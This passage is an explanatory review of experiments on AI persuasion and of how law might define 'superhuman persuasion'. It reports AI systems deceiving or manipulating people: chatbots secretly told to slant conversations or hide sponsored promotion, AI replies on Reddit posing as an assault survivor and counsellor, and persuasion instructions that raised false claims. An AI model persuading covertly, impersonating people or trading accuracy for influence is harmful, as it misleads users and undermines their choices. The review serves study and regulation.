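Chen and colleagues found a larger exception when they gave newer models the same instruction to use information that had worked so well in the Science study. The instruction raised the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the conversations, sources and statistics had no significant link with persuasion. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had the strongest link, but this may partly be because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced. GPT-5's result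 is harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. Presenting many facts is probably the main reason AI is more persuasive than humans in typed arguments about policy, but it does not make every model more persuasive.

### Personalisation

The evidence so far suggests that personalisation plays a small role in AI persuasion, although many people fear that AI will persuade by learning each person's weak points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several methods of personalisation. They gave models information about each participant, including the participant's explanation of their view and nine facts such as age and party, and trained some models to use this information. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

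Findings are mixed on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than generic ones, across four studies with 1,788 participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages on controversial political issues were not clearly better than a generic message.

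A calculation error made the debates with GPT-4 seem to be stronger evidence for personalisation than they were. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that GPT-4 with personal details did not significantly outperform GPT-4 without them. GPT-4 with personal details still outperformed human debaters, but the details may not be the reason. Their estimated benefit was large but very uncertain, so the experiment was probably too small to show whether they helped.

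The Science study was large enough to detect a small benefit, and its result deserves the most weight for political arguments with strangers. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that has talked with someone every night for a year. Such a system might draw on far more useful information than nine facts from a questionnaire, such as which friend's opinion its user values, or that he makes rash decisions when he can't sleep.

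### The cost in accuracy

The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the Science study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies also reduced accuracy slightly.

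Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions, post-training and personalisation would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version in the study. The share of inaccurate claims would also rise, from 16% to 30%.

The models did not necessarily persuade people by saying false things. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, offers a simpler explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones.

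In the voter experiments, AI systems arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, as Vargiu and Nai point out. The researchers had told every system to stick to the facts.

Listeners provide little protection against false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and participants felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

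A rule requiring accuracy might therefore do a lot of good without making AI much less persuasive on ordinary political questions, where each side has plenty of true facts. It would reduce AI's persuasiveness more for positions with little factual support, as happened when GPT-4o had to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments.

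## Whether experimental effects carry over to real life

People who disagree about whether AI persuasion is an emergency often accept the same experiments, but draw different conclusions about its effects in real life. In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay participants to talk with an AI about a subject they did not choose. The participants hear one side, often on an issue they have rarely thought about, and rate their agreement a few minutes later. In ordinary life, people can ignore a chatbot, forget what it told them, hear the other side, or agree with the chatbot and do nothing.

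### Attention that nobody pays for

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the closest test so far of AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbots could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

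Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

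One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about rent is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation about basic income. Participants who received more than twice as many of these remarks as others were no more persuaded.

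A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might leave. Even with the restrained version, participants rated the service as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they used it about as much during the study.

The experiment does not rule out a stronger effect from a hidden slant, because it covered only one issue and used models that had not been post-trained for persuasion. In an earlier test on the same service, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had been secretly told to favour social media when talking to about half of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the remarks about basic income. A hidden slant may therefore work much better on questions that users are already asking.

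### What it costs to reach people

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot must first get people to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* accounts for this by multiplying the effect on people who take part by the share of people who would take part.

In one experiment, talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The researchers then ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 to anyone who would talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages.

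- Share who took part: 73 ÷ 8,253 = 0.88%
- Lasting effect on those who took part: 5 points
- Effect on everyone who saw the advertisement: 0.88% × 5 = 0.044 points

That is about one person persuaded for every 2,300 who saw the advertisement. If half of all American adults saw it, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the overall effect to only 0.09 percentage points. For the original chatbot to have an effect of one full point, a fifth of the audience would have to talk to it.

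The researchers also compared the cost of several ways to reach people:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The estimate that chatbots persuade people more cheaply than video rests on assumptions that favour chatbots. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would keep its whole experimental effect in real life but that a video would keep only 1%, which put the cost of video at $100 per person persuaded. That 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost to about $7 and make video about seven times cheaper than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues later found newer models about one and a half times as persuasive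 as a campaign video, which would not close that gap.

Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. The survey site had about 110,000 active US users, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. By this reasoning, a fairly persuasive assistant that half the country consults could matter more than a much more persuasive one with few users, and the widely used assistant's owner would not have to buy advertisements to start conversations.

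### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting of a paid survey by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

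Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the results, covers the 478 posts that remained after deletions. Replies that used personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's history earned a delta 18% of the time. The rate was 17% for replies based only on the post, 9% for replies from a model trained to match the forum's style, and 3% for human replies.

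These results suggest that AI can persuade people who are not being paid to listen, though they are weak evidence about the general public, because people on this forum have asked for counterarguments. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the human figure includes careless replies, while the AI produced 16 drafts for each post and another model picked the best. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users, and the personalised version did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. But those users chose which posts to answer, whereas the researchers left out posts that required recent knowledge. Deletions also removed more than half of the posts, so the remaining ones may not be typical.

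404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that in some replies the AI also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may give special weight to a survivor's account of assault, so part of the effect may have come from the false identity rather than the argument.

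The experiment was a serious ethical failure. Critics objected that the forum's members had not given informed consent, and the lead researcher received a warning (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The researchers later decided not to publish the results (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so other scientists cannot examine the full study.

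Over four months, the members never suspected that AI had written the replies. This supports the worry about influence that users cannot detect, however large or small the effect really was.

### Familiar issues

Many experiments use issues on which people have weak opinions. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because politicians rarely discuss it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. The voter experiments fit this expectation, since AI persuaded Americans much less on Trump and Harris than on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

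However, people's views on familiar policies are easier to change than their views on famous candidates. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for decades, yet when Chen and colleagues had four leading models argue against people's views on raising it, 11% to 17% more of the participants switched sides than in the control group. Party loyalty may do more to keep people from changing their choice of candidate than their opinion on wages.

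### How long the effects last

Several research teams have contacted participants again weeks or months after the conversation.

| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
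| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The researchers followed up the conversations they could from the experiments in which AI beat elite debaters. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, though the remaining 0.4 could be chance. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

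AI's advantage over other methods can also fade. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook did at first, but the difference was smaller two months later.

Conspiracy beliefs may stay lower because the AI refutes the specific evidence a person relied on, whereas someone with a new opinion about taxes soon hears other arguments about them. The fading weakens the claim that AI persuasion is hard to undo, at least for a single conversation about policy. It is less reassuring shortly before an election, because a campaign needs its effect to last only until people vote. A chatbot could also repeat its arguments every week. The effect did not build up across the weekly surveys in the basic income experiment, but each exposure was very small.

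### Signing, giving and buying

A person can agree with a chatbot without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

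The effects extend to action, but opinion ratings predict these effects poorly. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to focus on facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, 16.2 points. The instruction with the largest effect on signing, 23.7 points, let the AI combine facts with techniques such as stirring emotions and helping people plan when to act.

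The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from prompting supporters to act rather than from converting opponents. Signing also takes little effort, and the researchers caution that their results may not extend to harder decisions such as getting vaccinated.

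Experiments on shopping may come closest to real life, because people already ask chatbots what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column below shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

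| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

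Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion made a large one, and labels and a warning did not significantly reduce its effect. This suggests that disclosing a payment may not lead customers to discount the advice.

It is less clear whether the persuaded readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. But around two thirds of participants preferred the dollar from the start, so few cared much about their choice. People may resist persuasion more when spending €480 of their own money.

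### Persuasion without instructions

In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined how models behave when nobody asks them to persuade. They took 40 questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations in which an AI also played the user. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in others.

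When AI models were given minimal instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies analysed contained at least one persuasion technique from a standard list. Of 372 popular human replies to the same questions, 63.4% did. The models relied most on logical argument, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human ones. They often used encouragement in conversations about mental health.

The list of techniques includes logic, evidence and encouragement, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics would also be counted. No real users took part, so the audit counts techniques without measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

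### When opposing persuaders cancel out

Experiments usually give each participant one persuader, whereas an election has at least two. Suppose a town's voters are evenly divided, and each of two campaigns has a chatbot that converts one in ten of the opposing voters it talks to. If each chatbot talks to 1,000 opposing voters, each campaign gains 100 voters from the other and the vote stays tied. If one chatbot talks to 3,000 and the other to 1,000, the first campaign has a net gain of 200 voters.

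For opposing AI persuasion to cancel out, the two sides need equal reach and equal skill. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded an average of 18.7% of participants across the issues, and Grok 4 persuaded 11.8%. All four models were also more effective when they argued for the liberal side, although this may be because the conservatives they talked to were easier to persuade. If both sides used the same supplier, and it secretly favoured one of them, that would also upset the balance.

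Sometimes only one side tries to persuade people. The maker of a sponsored washing machine pays for a chatbot to recommend it, but nobody pays for a chatbot to tell the customer that his old machine will last another five years. Even when someone does argue the other side, a person who consults a single assistant may not hear it.

Even perfectly balanced persuasion can change society. If both campaigns' chatbots make false claims, the election result may stay the same while voters on each side become more misinformed. Appeals to action do not cancel out either. For example, if each campaign's chatbot urges that campaign's supporters to protest, both groups will protest.

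### The 2026 midterm elections

Few chatbot conversations seem to have been about voting in the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations in August and September (0.74%) concerned the midterms. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations.

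These figures come from at least a month before election day, when fewer people were deciding how to vote. A small share can also be a large number of requests. If Americans had 100 million conversations with chatbots in a week, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote. That would be enough to matter in a close race if they all came from one district and the advice leaned one way, but they would matter much less if they were spread across the country.

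Campaigns can contact voters first, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold text conversations with them, which brings the format of the experiments into real elections. Campaigns also paid for advertisements made with AI. That spending shows they found AI useful, perhaps only because it made advertisements cheaper, but it does not measure how many votes AI changed. A campaign could estimate that by having its AI text a random half of the voters on its list and comparing how the two halves later say they voted.

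## Where the law could draw the line

Suppose a country bans "AI capable of superhuman persuasion", and a company there wants to release the system that beat debaters and canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The company's lawyer has every result from those experiments and still can't say whether the release would be legal, because lawmakers haven't said what the phrase means. (The experiments used six models from four companies. The example treats them as one system with their average results.)

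### What lawmakers would have to specify

The word "superhuman" implies a comparison, which could be with an ordinary member of the public, a professional or the best persuader alive. The comparison also depends on the task. The system changed opinions on British policies and raised small donations, but nobody tested whether it could sell a car, change a vote or make someone fall in love with it. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. For romantic attachment, it is hard to choose a human standard, because people usually fall in love with someone they know rather than a stranger they have exchanged messages with for 14 minutes.

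Whether a ban covers the system could also depend on the medium and on when changes of opinion are measured. All the conversations were typed, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in a courtroom or a negotiation. A spoken version of the system might therefore be legal while the typed version is not. If the law counted only lasting changes of opinion, the system's lead over human persuaders would be the 1.5 points that remained months later.

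Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a ban should depend on the use of personal data. The Athens Roundtable proposal, as The Future Society reports it, covers superhuman persuasion that behavioural targeting or psychological profiling makes possible. But researchers instructed one system, which has beaten some of the world's best debaters, to persuade by providing information. The Athens wording might therefore exempt it.

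Legislators would also have to decide whether the ban covers honest persuasion. If it does, a company can break the law by building a system that convinces people with accurate evidence. If it doesn't, measuring the change in opinion is not enough to settle a case, because the measurement doesn't show which claims changed people's minds.

### Six definitions applied to one system

| A system is illegal if it... | Result in the experiments | Is the system illegal? |
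|---|---|---|
| beats the average layperson | 8.2 points ahead of random members of the public | Yes |
| beats trained experts | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters, 5.9 ahead of canvassers | Yes |
| beats every individual tested | None of 318 estimates for human persuaders was higher | Yes |
| beats experts at human speed and length | 0.0 points ahead of coached debaters | No |
| brings most people to any chosen view in one conversation | 48% of initial opponents switched, on ten selected policies | Not on this evidence |
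| persuades by manipulation | Many factual claims, some of them false | Depends on what manipulation is |

The law could draw the line at **the average layperson**, the broadest of the definitions that compare AI with people. This would ban the system even at human speed, because the slowed version tied with the coached debaters, whose persuasive effect of 9.7 points was about twice that of ordinary people. The system consists of commercial chatbots instructed to persuade, so the ban would probably cover most leading chatbots.

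A standard based on trained experts must specify which experts to use and how large a lead over them would make a system illegal. If the threshold were 5 points, the system would be legal when compared with the debaters but illegal when compared with the canvassers. The margins of error, about 1.5 points either way, are wide enough to reverse both results. The company could also demand a comparison with negotiators or politicians.

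The law could require that a system be more persuasive than **every individual tested**. Whether the system meets this standard depends on a statistical choice, because a few people beat it before the researchers adjusted the estimates for luck. If the law used unadjusted estimates, a company could keep testing people until somebody got lucky and beat its system. Burtell and Woodside's standard of 99% of humans would be more stable, because a single lucky persuader could not change the result. The system would easily exceed that standard among people like those tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI.

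**Human speed and length.** Supporters of this definition could say that it measures skill, whereas the others also measure typing speed. But speed is part of what makes the system powerful, so a test that ignores it would understate that power. The tie is more useful as a hint about how to regulate. A government could limit persuasive systems to about 55 words every minute and a half, and a regulator could check this by timing their replies. The rule would also delay useful answers, such as replies to health questions. It might make the systems seem more human too, because participants rated the slowed system as more humanlike.

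**Most people, any view.** This is probably closest to what people imagine when they hear "superhuman persuasion". The 48% of opponents who switched fell just short of a majority. The debaters had picked the policies they expected to argue best, so the policies were far from a random sample of opinions. They did not include, for example, abolishing Britain's hospitals. A different set of ten policies might have pushed the figure above 50%, but even that would not show that the system could persuade people of any view.

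### Can a flood of arguments be manipulation?

To apply a ban on manipulation, a lawyer has to look at how the system beat the debaters. It made far more checkable claims than they did, and some of them were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

This looks quite unlike a guilt trip or a hidden image. Whether it is manipulation depends partly on which philosopher the lawyer asks.

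Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Participants could read every argument the system made, so its influence seems open. But people can read an argument without noticing what it is about the argument that moves them. The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people:

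- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Someone who weighs each claim, or finds the one that matters to them, is reasoning, while someone who is merely impressed by the length of the list is using a mental shortcut, probably without realising it. A system designed to exploit that shortcut would fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. The experiments do not show which of these processes explains the persuasion, so they cannot settle whether the system is manipulative in this sense.

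Robert Noggle's theory gives more weight to falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, or a choice against the person's own better judgement, as when a father gives in to nagging. Believing one of the system's false claims would be a mistake of the first kind. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief as faulty or whether the belief only has to be faulty. The second option would suit a law about AI better, because a court can check whether a claim was false more easily than it can establish what a chatbot knew.

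True claims can also mislead people. Suppose the system gives a voter 37 accurate facts in favour of a congestion charge and none against. She may form a false belief about the balance of evidence, concluding that the case is overwhelming when it is only good. But most human advocates do the same thing, including barristers who present only their own side's case.

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) says that manipulation has no single definition, but suggests that many cases involve influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Influence can do this without deceit. A chatbot that gives a patient six more reasons whenever she starts to think about the last six may fail to respect that capacity, even if all the reasons are good.

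Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise think that a manipulator can damage people's deliberation without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. A speaker could do this by deliberately giving a conscientious listener, who tries to take all the evidence seriously, more claims than she can assess. Michael Cholbi suggests that a manipulator can also wear down a person's resistance until they form an intention that does not reflect their values.

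Probably neither happened in the experiments. Participants could leave after the second exchange, which makes it less likely that the system wore them down. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims might leave people unable to work out what matters most, and that the system's long, fast messages may have given participants less chance to think of objections. But opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the system's effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders. This is only modest evidence that participants had thought about the arguments, because both effects had mostly disappeared.

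A definition that counts influence as manipulation only because there is a lot of it would also be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that they don't want to hear them. This is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation, whether a person or a chatbot does it.

Making many claims does not seem manipulative in itself, but making many false ones, faster than anyone can check them, may be. A ban on manipulation could therefore permit one of the models in the experiments and prohibit another that was equally persuasive but less accurate.

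Lawyers might still want a more precise definition of manipulation than philosophers can supply. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no clear boundary and that cases resemble the standard examples more or less closely. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law, provided it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

Michael Klenk's theory could help a regulator find one such form. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without regard for whether their method reveals good reasons. The post-training method that selected the most persuasive of several drafts fits this description rather well. A company that used such a method without checking whether the winning reply was accurate or relevant would have records of doing so. A regulator could read those records without having to decide what anyone was thinking.

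### Clear limits and obvious wrongs

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, lists three properties that a prohibition should ideally have. It should be clear, with the banned behaviour well defined and measurable. The behaviour should be obviously unacceptable, causing severe harm and violating widely shared norms. The prohibition should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, places and times.

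A capability ban can be clear only if it is very specific. For example, it might forbid companies to release any system that, in typed conversations of up to 15 minutes with British adults, shifts opinions on policies from an official list by more than 12 points compared with a neutral chat. The lawyer could apply this at once. The system's effect was about 13.9 points, so it would be illegal. But the 12-point limit is arbitrary, and the ban would not cover a spoken version. It is also not obviously wrong to exceed the limit by using true facts.

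By contrast, the definitions that describe something obviously unacceptable are hard to apply. Almost everyone would be alarmed by a machine that could persuade most people of any view in one conversation, but no company could test its system on every possible view. Most people already condemn manipulation but disagree about what it includes.

Any law that relies on a measured effect is hard to make universal. The system's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 points on one policy to 9.6 on another. In separate experiments with a Google model, Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed significantly between Britain, the United States and India, and between conversations about public policy, finance and health. A system could therefore exceed the limit in Britain but not in India. Each country could set its own test, but a company would then need a separate result for each market.

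The World Economic Forum article concedes that some of its examples lack one or more of these properties. For instance, it is hard to define what counts as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, because that depends on what the person already knows and intends. Lawmakers can tolerate some vagueness there because nobody has a right to such help. But people have good reasons to want persuasive explanations, so a vague ban on persuasive ability would do more damage. The article's examples do not include persuasion, but they do include impersonating a human, and a chatbot company could follow a ban on impersonation much more easily than a ban on persuasive ability.

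### When human persuaders use AI

A limit set relative to humans shifts as humans change, unlike a fixed limit of 12 points. The human persuaders in the experiments had to argue without AI help, but a real canvasser can ask a chatbot what to say next.

Suppose such help raised the coached debaters' effect from 9.7 points to 13. The system's lead would shrink from about 4 points to about 1, and the company could argue that its product was now barely superhuman. Yet the product would be just as persuasive as before, and the public would face more persuasion overall. In the extreme case, human persuaders would copy out whatever the system wrote, which would make them about as persuasive as the system, and no system could count as superhuman.

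Lawmakers could specify that the comparison is with people who have no AI help, but that standard might also shift. If canvassers rely on chatbots for ten years, they may get worse at arguing on their own, and a system that was once legal could become illegal without any change to it. Training seems to affect the standard less, since coaching barely helped the debaters. The simplest solution is to fix the standard at a result from a particular year, such as the coached debaters' 9.7 points in 2026. The law would then set an ordinary numerical limit, and "superhuman" would only describe where the number came from.

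Some Athens participants favoured measuring how much AI helps a person persuade. The Future Society describes their interest in "uplift studies", which compare people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone. A law based on such studies could limit how much a system adds to a person's own ability, which would fit concerns that fraudsters and propagandists will use AI as a tool. But the gain depends on who uses the system. If people let it write everything for them, an ordinary person would gain about 8 points and an elite debater fewer than 5. A regulator worried about amateur fraudsters would therefore set a different limit from one worried about professional campaigners.

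### Laws that define a system by its results

Lawmakers could try to avoid these choices by banning any system with bad enough results. The Athens participants came close to this with their test of whether a system puts many users' autonomy at risk. Before release, a company can run experiments to measure how far its system changes opinions, but it can't measure how many users will lose their independence, because that depends on how many people use the system, for how long and for what.

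In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, sets out the general objection to defining a banned technology by its outcome. She discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Some campaigners define the banned technology as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argues that a law defined only by this outcome cannot apply until the harm has happened, and that it gives developers no fair notice because they have nothing to check a new system against.

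She prefers measurable limits like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile's ability to carry 500 kg for 300 km. She also wants penalties that apply regardless of intent. She expects that without precise limits, companies' lawyers will find gaps in the law, much as they help multinationals avoid tax without technically evading it.

Her argument is weaker for persuasion than for extinction, because courts would still exist to punish the maker of a chatbot that had misled a million people. A law can also refer to likely results. Article 5 covers manipulation that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, contrary to Hernandez's claim that the EU's bans take effect only once harm is measurable. The problem of notice remains, because a company has to predict the harm. For a similar reason, Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should look at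 manipulative methods as well as results. Researchers can reliably observe what a model does before anyone knows how it will affect users.

An earlier essay, *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), questioned whether the difficulty of defining AGI was such a problem, since courts apply vague terms all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. By that reasoning, lawmakers can accept more vagueness in a law on persuasion than in one on AGI, unless supporters of a ban are right that changes in a whole society's beliefs would be very hard to undo.

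One reader of her essay suggested getting around the problem by starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves. For persuasion, a government might ban every system that is more persuasive than an ordinary person and raise the threshold later. That would take most leading chatbots off the market while officials learned which ones were dangerous, which seems a serious drawback.

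Japan's tax authority keeps some of its rules ambiguous, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions and acts against companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. A persuasion regulator could similarly publish worked examples, as the European Commission has done for manipulation. But this approach gives officials a great deal of discretion, and letting them decide afterwards which political arguments went too far is more dangerous than letting them do so for tax deductions.

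Another proposal was to treat every system as AGI unless its maker can verify that it could not be. A critic answered that the same approach would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. A third reader suggested more sensible ways to rule out harmless objects, since nothing built to a 1925 design or weighing less than a kilogram is a nuclear weapon. A law on persuasion could include similar exemptions. For example, it might automatically permit any system no more persuasive than those on sale before 2024, so that a small developer with a modest chatbot would know it was legal.

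The readers also discussed the former US ban on assault weapons as an example of a detailed law behind a simple campaign phrase. The law listed particular models and features, and it restricted magazines that held more than ten rounds. One reader objected that many of these details had little to do with preventing deaths, since the law targeted rifles that looked military but not more powerful hunting rifles. A law on persuasion could also restrict details that have little to do with the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a limit of 12 factual claims per conversation would be about as easy to check as the size of a magazine, but it would stop a hospital's chatbot from explaining a treatment thoroughly while still allowing a fraudster's chatbot to deceive someone with a single lie.

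## How persuasive ability can be tested before release

Whatever definition lawmakers choose, a company needs a test that it can run before release and that a regulator can repeat. The most direct test is an experiment with real people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Akbulut and colleagues ran one on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, and that the company has published the materials so that others can run the same test.

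### Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In the American finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. Gemini argued for one of the funds over at least five exchanges, and participants then divided the money again. Afterwards they could keep a $1 bonus or stake some of it on their choice. The health experiments used invented food supplements, and the policy experiments used national issues such as police use of facial recognition.

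About a third of the participants talked with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques (explicit steering). Another third talked with a version that had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). The first version resembles a chatbot used by a propagandist, and the second resembles a shop's chatbot that has been told to sell. The control group read one-sided information cards.

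One measure of efficacy was how many people switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, among those who started on the other side:

| Subject | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

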